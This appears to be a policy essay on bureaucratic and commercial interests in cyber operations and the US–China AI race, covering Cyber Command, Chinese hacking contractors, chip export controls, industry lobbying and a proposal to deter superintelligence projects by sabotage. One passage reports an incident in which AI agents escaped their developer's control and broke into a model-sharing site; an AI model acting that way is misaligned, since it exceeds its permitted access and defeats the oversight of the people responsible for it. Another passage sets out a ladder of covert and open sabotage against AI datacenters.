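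Outsiders can rarely check how well cyber operations work. Trump said that a cyberattack had cut the power during the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Experts told Otto's publication that the physical attacks alone could explain the outages.

Some of the pressure for growth comes from Congress. In April, Representative Pat Fallon asked why the budget request did not do more for the command's own reform plan. Sutton answered that she wanted more skilled people rather than simply a bigger force. Two months later, the Senate narrowly rejected an amendment to create a separate Cyber Force under the Army (Novelly, 2026, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*). A separate service would have given hackers their own generals and promotion system, and more influence over budgets.

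### China's services and their contractors

China put its military hackers into a new Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015. It broke up that force in April 2024 and created a Cyberspace Force that answers directly to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service, runs much of the cyber spying through provincial bureaus. China publishes no staff or budget figures for these organizations.

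Bureaus of China's security and police ministries buy from private hacking companies. In February 2024, someone posted internal files from one of them, the Shanghai contractor i-Soon, in which employees complained about low pay and sought government contracts. American prosecutors charged eight of its staff in March 2025. They said that i-Soon's price was $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that it sometimes stole data before it had a buyer. They also said it had sold or tried to sell data to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries. Such companies profit from continued hacking, but in the leaked files they appear as weak suppliers competing for small orders, with little sign of influence over policy.

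American officials have good reason to worry about Chinese hackers but sometimes describe them misleadingly. Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, told a House budget hearing in 2023 that Chinese hackers would outnumber his cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if his entire cyber staff worked on China. The ratio left out the NSA and Cyber Command. In *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* (Sutton, 2026), the Pentagon cites two Chinese groups as evidence that China is preparing for conflict. This is convincing for Volt Typhoon, which broke into American power, water and transport systems that hold little worth stealing. The other group, Salt Typhoon, broke into telephone companies, which are a normal target for spies.

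In 2024 a Chinese government agency for computer viruses used the theory of organizational stakes as propaganda, claiming that American intelligence agencies had invented Volt Typhoon to get money from Congress and to save Section 702, a surveillance law that needed renewal. Rudd did tell senators that there was "no substitute" for intelligence collected under that law. But Microsoft and several allied governments had also found the Volt Typhoon break-ins, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged them at a private meeting.

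### Hacking companies under government direction

On August 12, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that lets American companies take part in hacking foreign criminals under federal direction. The White House published the text, except for a classified annex, as *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). A company signs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security after a check of its staff, facilities and past performance. It may then propose an operation, but it needs written approval from two directors, one from each department. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. The directors may not approve any operation likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to count as a use of force or an armed attack under international law.

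The presidential memo's targets are foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans. It excludes only a group that is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and officials must assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, reads the exclusion more broadly and concludes that state-associated groups are off limits. The US Treasury has said that the alleged leader of Evil Corp, a Russian crime group, worked for Russian intelligence while his group stole for profit. Such a group could still be a target. Michael Daniel, a former White House official quoted by Defense One, thinks targeting such groups could force Moscow either to admit its ties or to let the group take the damage. He also warns that hitting Russian intelligence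 officers by mistake would have much greater consequences.

Pay and legal protection for the private companies were still unresolved in mid-October, DiMolfetta reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026). The memorandum creates no new funding, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). The method of payment matters because the companies propose the targets. A fee per operation, unlike a fixed retainer, would give them a reason to look for more operations.

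The program could create a new group of companies with a commercial stake in offensive hacking. The law firm Steptoe says it could "usher in a new industry of offensive cyber contractors". Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, had already noticed in the spring that people in Silicon Valley with no government ties were offering ideas, according to Defense One's *US push to counter hackers draws industry deeper into offensive cyber debate* (2026). Joyce now works for a firm that invests in young cybersecurity companies, so he is well placed to observe this interest but also has a stake in it. A security chief quoted in the same article said his peers agree that private companies do not want to hack for the government. They worry about lawsuits and retaliation against their staff. WilmerHale (2026), another law firm, doubts that the program differs much from existing contracts.

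Even a successful program would give these companies little reason to oppose an agreement with China, since they would be working against thieves. That could change, because a draft of the national cyber strategy would also have used companies against state-sponsored hackers, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025). For now, the contractors who already supply the military and intelligence agencies have the larger stake.

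### The norms of 2015 and later talks

In July 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms at the United Nations. They said states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer break-ins. They also encouraged states to report flaws in software. None of the norms forbids spying or preparing an attack.

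Russia raised the subject of limits on cyber operations at the UN in 1998, and American officials resisted its proposals for a treaty. Richard Clarke, who worked on cybersecurity in the Clinton White House, admitted in *Cyber War* (2010) that he had opposed a treaty partly because he saw the proposal as propaganda and partly because the United States had not yet explored what it wanted to do in cyberwar. This is unusually direct evidence of a government keeping its options open, though Clarke was not speaking for any one agency.

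Pentagon lawyers have since continued to read the legal limits loosely. In a 2020 speech at a Cyber Command conference, the department's general counsel, Paul Ney, said that international law did not clearly forbid every unauthorized operation on another country's networks. The command's doctrine depends on that reading. But the French armed forces ministry, which has its own offensive cyber unit, took a stricter view in 2019, saying that such intrusions into French systems could violate French sovereignty. A military with an offensive unit therefore doesn't always argue for the loosest rule.

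The norm on software flaws was more demanding for the NSA, which uses some of the flaws it finds. The agency said in 2015 that it disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it used them first. It had exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years when thieves published its tool for doing so in 2017. North Korean and Russian hackers then used the tool in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

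Some companies wanted stronger rules. Microsoft, whose products hackers constantly attack, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" in 2017 to protect civilians from state hacking. In 2018, Microsoft and more than 30 other technology companies promised not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses.

The UN talks broke down in 2017 because Cuba and other countries would not accept language on self-defense and the laws of war, saying it would turn cyberspace into a battlefield. Later UN groups reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and in July 2025 governments agreed on a permanent forum. Agencies may have influenced their governments' instructions, but the public record mostly shows diplomats disagreeing about law.

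### Obama, Xi and commercial theft

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its own companies. Obama had threatened sanctions, and American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers the year before. The agreement required nothing new of American agencies, which already said they did not steal for companies, and it let them go on spying for the government. They still doubted it would work. When a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, that month whether he was optimistic, Clapper said no.

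FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen steeply. The decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement, so the agreement was not its only cause. Xi was also prosecuting corrupt officers and reorganizing the army, where some hackers may have been stealing for private profit. In November 2018 Joyce, then at the NSA, said that attacks had dropped dramatically after the agreement but that China was now well beyond its limits. His statement is fairly credible, since an official who only wanted to stress the threat would have left out the drop. By then the United States and China were in a trade war, and the Ministry of State Security and its contractors had taken over much of the work from the army.

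### The market for hacking tools

A hacking tool usually exploits a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Brokers have publicly offered millions of dollars for a way into a phone that requires no action by its owner. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of mostly Western countries that coordinates export controls, agreed to require licenses for some of these tools.

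Security companies fought the American version of the Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls on intrusion software. The Commerce Department published a draft in 2015, and Google and others objected that it would stop researchers from sharing information about flaws across borders. The government dropped the draft, won exemptions from the other Wassenaar members in 2017, and issued a rule in 2021. This is a clear case of vendors weakening a limit on hacking. They had a commercial interest, but they were also right that defenders need many of the same tools as attackers and that the draft was too broad.

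Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to restrain the sale and misuse of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 governments supported its voluntary code, which includes controlling exports and supervising their own agencies' use of the tools. Britain's cybersecurity agency, part of the spy service GCHQ, warned in 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought such software in the previous decade. GCHQ can build its own tools, so it loses an advantage when any government can buy them. It therefore has a reason to favor limits on the market, as long as they don't restrict its own operations.

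Vendors have defended their access to customers. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, says it supports international standards but has also lobbied for years to get off an American trade blacklist. The agencies' own suppliers can also be a security risk. In October 2025, a former manager at L3Harris, an American defense contractor, pleaded guilty to selling eight secret hacking tools to a Russian broker.

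### Why hacking is hard to limit

Verification is much harder for software than for missiles. Inspectors can count missiles without disabling them, but examining a hacking tool reveals which flaw it uses, and the tool becomes useless once the software's maker fixes that flaw. Secret access to a network is also lost if anyone reveals it, because the network's owner will close it. A government therefore can't offer to give up these tools or this access, since describing them would put them at risk, and its rival could never be sure that it hadn't kept copies.

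AI may weaken part of this argument. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it was holding back a model that could find unknown software flaws on a massive scale, and Defense One reported that intelligence agencies were interested in it. If flaws become easy to find, agencies will lose less by revealing one, though defenders will also fix them faster.

Espionage looks like preparation for an attack. Spies and saboteurs both find a flaw, plant hidden code and map the network, and the saboteur then gives a final command to destroy something. The August memorandum's definition of surveillance includes collecting information for later attacks. A ban on preparing attacks would therefore stop much spying, which no large power has offered to give up.

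These obstacles would keep limits weak even if every agency were selfless. But they don't fully explain the weakness, because the 2015 agreement seems to have reduced commercial theft for a while even though nobody could inspect for that either. Victims and security companies reported what they found, and Washington could threaten sanctions. The agreement restricted a purpose that American agencies did not pursue, and the Pall Mall code mostly restricts other people's tools. Organizational interest could explain this pattern, but so could a government that values its own spying and would have rejected stricter limits without pressure from the agencies.

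### When spies oppose attacks

Intelligence agencies sometimes argue for restraint, because an attack can destroy their access. In 2008 the CIA and Saudi Arabia were running a website to watch Islamist militants. The American military thought militants were using it to plan attacks on its troops in Iraq, and took it down over the CIA's objections. The *Washington Post*, which revealed the dispute in 2010, reported that the operation also disrupted more than 300 other servers, some in Texas.

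Ashton Carter, Obama's last defense secretary, wrote in 2017 that Cyber Command had been a disappointment in the war against the Islamic State. When it did produce something useful, he wrote, intelligence agencies tended to delay it or try to prevent its use because it might hinder their collection. These agencies were protecting their sources and had no particular wish for an agreement to limit cyber operations. Their caution still limited attacks, but it would disappear if they thought they were about to lose their access anyway.

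Cyber Command and the NSA share a leader, so one person largely decides whether to spy on a target or attack it. Trump's advisers wanted to separate the two jobs, but The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader* reports that his administration shelved the idea because dividing the organizations would have taken up to three years and rebuilding them another three. The officer then running both had argued for keeping them together, while some intelligence officials complained that the command hoarded NSA resources. With separate directors, more disputes over whether to spy or attack would probably reach the president, and the NSA would have a stronger reason to object.

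Cyber Command does some work that could continue under an agreement. Other governments invite its teams to look for intruders on their networks, and the teams went on more than two dozen of these missions in 2025. They often publish the malicious software they find, which can make a rival's tools useless even without a treaty. The teams have skills that an inspection service would need, much as missile units supplied some of the first inspectors for the INF Treaty. But a rival would have to let them into its own networks, and would reasonably suspect them of leaving malicious software behind.

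## AI companies and the race with China

Companies that sell hacking to governments are mostly small, but the companies that build AI are among the most valuable in the world. Many AI companies have promoted the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are in a contest for AI supremacy that one must win. They have used it to ask for contracts, lighter regulation and public money. An agreement between the two countries to slow down would weaken that argument. But AI companies also compete with Chinese developers, so some would worry about China even if the government had nothing to give them.

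### How the race narrative spread

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace the narrative of an AI race with China in *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished paper from April 2026. Liu, a journalist, presents much of the same argument in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. She relies mainly on what people in the industry said in advertisements, congressional testimony, essays and comments to the government. She also cites their contracts, donations and government jobs, along with interviews with China specialists.

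In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that restricting facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

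The narrative of a race with China supported limits on trade under President Biden, and deregulation and exports under President Trump. Some Biden officials believed that the first country to build AGI might gain lasting dominance, and in October 2022 the government restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser under Trump, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "effectively proven wrong", and David Sacks, who led Trump's AI policy, redefined winning the race as getting the world to run on American technology.

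The same race has thus been used to justify both keeping chips from China and selling them more widely. This is good evidence that the narrative can suit whoever uses it, but weaker evidence that companies caused the policies. A history built from examples of people invoking China does not show how often they did so and failed. Biden's officials also restricted chip sales against the interests of Nvidia, the largest seller.

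Politicians also did not rely on companies for their views on China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and finds that both senators and company witnesses expressed what it calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests.

### OpenAI's appeal to the White House

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and received more than 10,000 comments, according to the White House (2025). The submission from OpenAI (2025), dated March 13, follows the steps of securitization quite closely. The speaker is Christopher Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, and the audience is the White House science office. Lehane presents a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" as a threat to American leadership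 in AI, which he connects to prosperity, freedom and national security. He proposes five groups of measures.

| What OpenAI asked for | How it invoked China | What OpenAI could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law overriding state rules on the safety of advanced models | State laws bind American companies more easily than Chinese ones | Lower costs and less liability |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the data anyway | A stronger position against authors and publishers |
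| Tax credits, loans and faster permits for datacenters | Investment will otherwise go to Chinese-backed projects | Cheaper and faster construction |
| Chip controls on China, but no caps for friendly countries | The world should build on American AI | More foreign customers and weaker rivals |
| Faster security approvals and money for classified models | China is adopting AI in its government and military | Government contracts |

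On copyright, the submission says that if Chinese developers have free access to data and American companies don't, "the race for AI is effectively over". Two of the infrastructure requests resemble emergency measures. One is a national security waiver from environmental review, and the other would use the Defense Production Act to put datacenters ahead of other buyers of turbines and transformers. Most of the rest is ordinary lobbying. OpenAI acknowledged, for example, that only Congress could override state laws.

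The White House accepted much of this. The Action Plan of July 2025 called for fewer regulations, faster construction, pressure against state AI laws and quicker government purchasing, though it left out copyright. In Congress, the House had passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

OpenAI's influence on the plan is uncertain because the White House already agreed with much of what it said. Trump had revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day in office. OpenAI's submission opens with a quotation from Trump's January order, which made "global dominance" in AI official policy. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* quotes Lehane describing the administration as "incredibly accessible". OpenAI's competitors wanted some of the same things. Just Security compared several submissions and found that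 Anthropic went further than OpenAI on government use of AI, proposing an audit of every federal task that AI might improve.

That October, OpenAI (2025) also cited competition with China to argue for more electricity, noting that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. The difference is real, but most of the Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which run at full power for fewer hours than gas or nuclear plants. Citing the same threat to support every request is grounds for some suspicion, although a strong rival could well be ahead in more than one area.

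### Contracts, regulation and investment returns

Military suppliers have the most familiar kind of stake. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares AI training data, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Transformer reports that Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale AI got a $249 million agreement in 2022. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024.

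Military work matters much less to the companies that build the largest models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that in 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. By September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, 150 times as much. A government could not use contracts of that size to buy these companies' consent to an agreement with China.

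AI companies have more to gain from lighter regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that required safety testing of the most powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to back sympathetic candidates and oppose policies that might help China gain superiority in AI.

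The argument has since spread to local disputes over datacenters. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes industry allies attacking Senator Bernie Sanders for sharing a panel with two Chinese scholars. It also cites a report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to present China as a technological threat.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts that AI poses real security problems but rejects three assumptions behind the claim that dropping regulation would help to solve them: that it would produce a lasting lead, that the rules removed really slow companies down, and that it would do more for security than the lost safeguards did. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, so the benefit of extra speed may be brief. But a supporter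 of the race could use the same figures to argue that the United States must not delay.

Investors can profit from the narrative without selling anything to the government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a widely read 2024 essay that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for enormous spending on datacenters and power. Soon afterward he started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and datacenters. The fund reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion. He may simply have bet on what he believed, but his investors do better if governments and companies follow his advice.

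The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, calls the arms race a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them state patronage. It also contrasts Altman's statement that regulation was "essential" with his later lobbying against a safety provision.

### Chip sellers against chip buyers

AI companies disagree about export controls on chips. Nvidia earns its money from chips and wants to sell them in China. It has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic buys chips and sells access to its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls because he fears that China could overtake the United States militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Tighter controls also do Anthropic little harm and hold back developers whose cheap models compete with its own. Both Amodei's sincere fears and his company's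 interests favor tighter controls, so we can't tell from his support which matters more.

Chinese companies disagree for similar reasons. In a debate reported by *IT Brief New Zealand*, a supporter of the controls quoted the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as saying that money had never been his company's problem, but chip bans were. But Chinese chipmakers gain when their customers can't buy from Nvidia. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites evidence that the controls have encouraged Chinese substitutes. In March 2026 the *South China Morning Post* reported that scholars and entrepreneurs in the chip industry were asking Beijing to fund self-reliance.

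| Company or industry | Main business | Position on American chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips | Wants looser controls |
| Anthropic | Buys chips, sells models | Wants tighter controls |
| OpenAI | Buys chips, sells models | In 2025, wanted them kept on China and eased for friendly countries |
| DeepSeek | Needs chips, releases models freely | Complains of them |
| Chinese chipmakers | Sell substitutes for American chips | Gain customers from them |

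Chip controls have produced the open controversy that Friedman expects when a policy divides powerful interests. American policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier controls, then reversed the decision in July. Nvidia then agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue, which resembles a side payment. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the shift mainly to American business leaders' search for foreign profits, but adds that the old controls may have spurred as much Chinese innovation as they prevented.

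### Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks

Three people with ties to several of these companies wrote the sabotage proposal. One of them, Eric Schmidt, ran Google for ten years. From 2019 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created to advise it and the president. Its other members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In 2021 the commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Several people connected with the commission later held senior government jobs.

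CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities linked to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. It found no sign that he had broken any rule. He was also an early investor in Anthropic and later started a company that makes military drones. Higher military spending on AI could raise the value of these investments, but Schmidt was already a billionaire and had warned about China for years. Readers of the commission's report could not easily have known about his investments, which is a reason for commissions to publish their members' holdings.

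Wang bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". About six weeks later he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks. The same week, Scale AI announced a Pentagon contract for software agents that help commanders plan operations. In June, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI for about $14 billion and hired Wang to lead its work on superintelligence.

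Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose political arm sponsored SB 1047. He has advised xAI and Scale AI for a dollar a year. In 2024 he gave up his shares in Gray Swan, a security company he had helped found, after critics said SB 1047 could bring it business.

These ties do not all favor the same policy. The paper's advice to secure supplies of drones and AI chips could help some of Schmidt's and Wang's businesses. But the paper also opposes a government crash program to build AGI, which a congressional commission had recommended in 2024 and which would have brought AI companies a lot of money. A threat to sabotage bids for superintelligence would also endanger the datacenters of Meta, which later hired Wang. Commercial interest therefore explains the authors' support for a stronger American AI industry better than it explains their central idea.

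### The evidence for a rivalry

Critics of the race narrative have funders and affiliations too. *Transformer* gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds Liu's fellowship and has been a major supporter of Hendrycks's center. Liu's article discloses that the foundation funded two of the research organizations whose influence on Biden's officials she describes, gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links to Anthropic. Abiri teaches at Peking University. These ties don't refute the critics' arguments, and the foundation is not obviously protecting itself when it pays for criticism of its own network.

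Their best evidence comes from Chinese policy. China's national plan for applying AI, AI+, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI (Chan (2026)). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They warn that an American race to superintelligence could provoke China into racing too.

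Published plans can't rule out a secret program, as Biopreparat showed. But a large AI project would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory because it needs enormous datacenters. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI datacenters had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

The competition between companies is much closer. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed from an estimated 12 to 14 months to just two or three months. In April 2026, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, an AI model marketplace, were Chinese. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best freely downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed models. American companies would have reason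 to fear such competitors regardless of Beijing's plans for AGI.

Chinese thinking may also be changing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba already say they want to build AGI, although Chinese companies spend much less on it than American ones do. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could endanger human survival. The essay reads more like an argument for controlling AI than for racing to build it.

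Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, who called the race to decisive dominance a "dangerous fiction", thinks it plausible that AI could one day give the leader a lasting advantage (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). The United States and China clearly compete over AI, but it is much less clear that they are racing toward the same goal, or that the first to arrive would win everything.

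China's ministries also have a stake in the race. The country's economic planning commission blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins, according to Zhang (2026), so the contest with America gives the commission power over deals as well as budgets. The science ministry has found a role in international cooperation. Its vice minister promoted China's part in United Nations rules for AI in May 2026, according to *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong, 2026). China publishes nothing like American lobbying records, so it is hard to tell whether either body changed the leadership's mind.

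American talk of a race can also weaken Chinese officials and scholars who want limits. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the United States published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

### The calls for restraint in September 2026

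AI companies do not simply want to keep the race going, since their leaders have asked everyone to slow down. On the weekend of September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to improve its best models more slowly, and within a day leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* attributes the timing to warnings from AI researchers, evidence of people misusing AI, and an incident that summer in which OpenAI lost control of a group of AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Shares in AI companies fell after the announcements.

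Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who wrote the council's analysis, compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In this invented example, higher numbers are better for the company.

| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Company A is better off racing whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get a payoff of 2, though each would get 3 if both slowed down. A selfish company would therefore support a slowdown that also bound its rivals. Leading companies might also like an agreement that preserved their lead over newcomers, and voicing concern about safety could help them head off a harsher law. Calls for a joint slowdown are thus compatible with self-interest, but not with the idea that companies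 always want a race.

A company that slows down alone provides better evidence of sincerity. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's initial public offering, and on September 28 the company halted the release of a new model. The next day he said that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". These steps probably cost OpenAI something, but it was also seeking private money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion and introduced several new products the same week. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, adds that the *New York Times* had just reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins.

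Anthropic also had a lot to lose. Its leaked prospectus for investors described how the company could become worth more than $2 trillion, while warning that its technology could threaten human survival. Companies have a legal reason to list every serious risk in such a document, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Amodei's essay is stronger evidence because no securities lawyer would have required it.

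### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump met AI company leaders at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Brockman, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would watch over it.

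The accord fits an interest theory better than the calls for restraint did. It did not require anyone to slow down, and some of the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. It also gave them a reply to people demanding legislation. Still, outside audits could expose embarrassing problems, and according to the text, writing the steps into law later may make sense. Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu, while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

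By then the race narrative no longer depended on the companies. They had spent years telling officials that the United States must not slow down, but when some of their leaders asked for a slower pace in September, Trump did not change his message. He said the contest with China would have a winner and a loser, with no second place. Shortly before the signing, the two governments had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but he told reporters he had not wanted to do much with China "because we're leading".

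### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any such restrictions and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March 2026. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one version of the label was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, issued under a different law. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

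A company that wanted only military contracts would have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's refusal had some commercial advantages, since the company competes for researchers who care about safety, and its app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart soon after the break. The $200 million ceiling on its 2025 award was also only one ten-thousandth of the $2 trillion value it hoped to reach. But a supply-chain label can drive away other customers who do business with the government, and Anthropic evidently expected serious harm from it, because it fought the label in court.

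In the dispute, Anthropic objected to particular uses of its model. It had accepted military work and still wanted tighter chip controls, so the dispute does not show that it opposed the rivalry with China. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. Within a day of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work and said the contract had similar limits.

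## The proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

Most of the AI projects that states might sabotage belong to private companies. Hendrycks and colleagues think states already have the motive and the means, and that the threat could deter any of them from rushing to build superintelligence. Under their proposal, MAIM, agencies would prepare for sabotage for some years and then rely more and more on inspection.

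### From spying to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and each generation designs the next. A state that got far ahead this way might invent weapons that nobody could resist, or find a way to track every nuclear submarine. It might also lose control of its own AI. Either outcome would endanger rivals, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack.

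The paper arranges the possible attacks as a ladder whose steps both sides should know, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues write mostly about what "states" would do, so the agencies in this table are inferred from their current jobs.

| Step | Examples | Likely American agencies | Likely Chinese agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their phones | NSA, CIA | Ministry of State Security |
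| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data, making chips fail more often, blackmailing staff | CIA, Cyber Command | Ministry of State Security, Cyberspace Force |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a datacenter's cooling or power | Cyber Command | Cyberspace Force |
| Physical attack | Striking a datacenter or its power plant | Air Force, Navy | Rocket Force, air force |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many datacenters, threatening targets unrelated to AI | All the armed services | All the armed services |

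Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that physical attacks would be necessary. They advise states to expand their stock of cyberattacks, build large datacenters far from cities and agree not to fortify them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against letting the standoff last for decades. The threat of sabotage would give each state leverage to demand inspections of its rival. AI systems might do the inspecting. They would examine code on site and report only whether the facility was obeying the rules. States could also build a joint off-switch. Eventually, several governments might supervise a slow intelligence recursion together and share the benefits.

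The paper's appendix suggests measuring deterrence by the number of critical unknown software flaws that could disable a major AI project. A sabotage unit would like this measure because it could ask for money every year to find new flaws as software makers fixed the old ones, and because the count would not measure progress toward inspections.

### Who would gain from the mission

Cyber Command, which already requests billions of dollars a year for operations, would probably gain the most. AI developers constantly replace their hardware and software, so its teams would have to keep breaking in. The command would also gain influence over AI policy because few other organizations could describe a rival's projects from the inside. The CIA would have a new reason to recruit people who work in AI laboratories, and companies that sell hacking tools would have a new use to advertise. The Air Force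 would probably gain less, since it would only be adding some buildings to an already long list of targets.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that these agencies hardly need a new mission, because spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it "is their mandate even in low-stakes situations". They cite no orders or budgets, but the claim is plausible, since the Chinese group Volt Typhoon broke into American power and water systems without a doctrine of AI deterrence to justify it.

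If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, MAIM would give the agencies a public justification, and perhaps money, for work they already do. They would then lose little if an agreement ended MAIM, because their wider mandate would survive. But they would probably keep preparing attacks on datacenters after their governments had signed the agreement.

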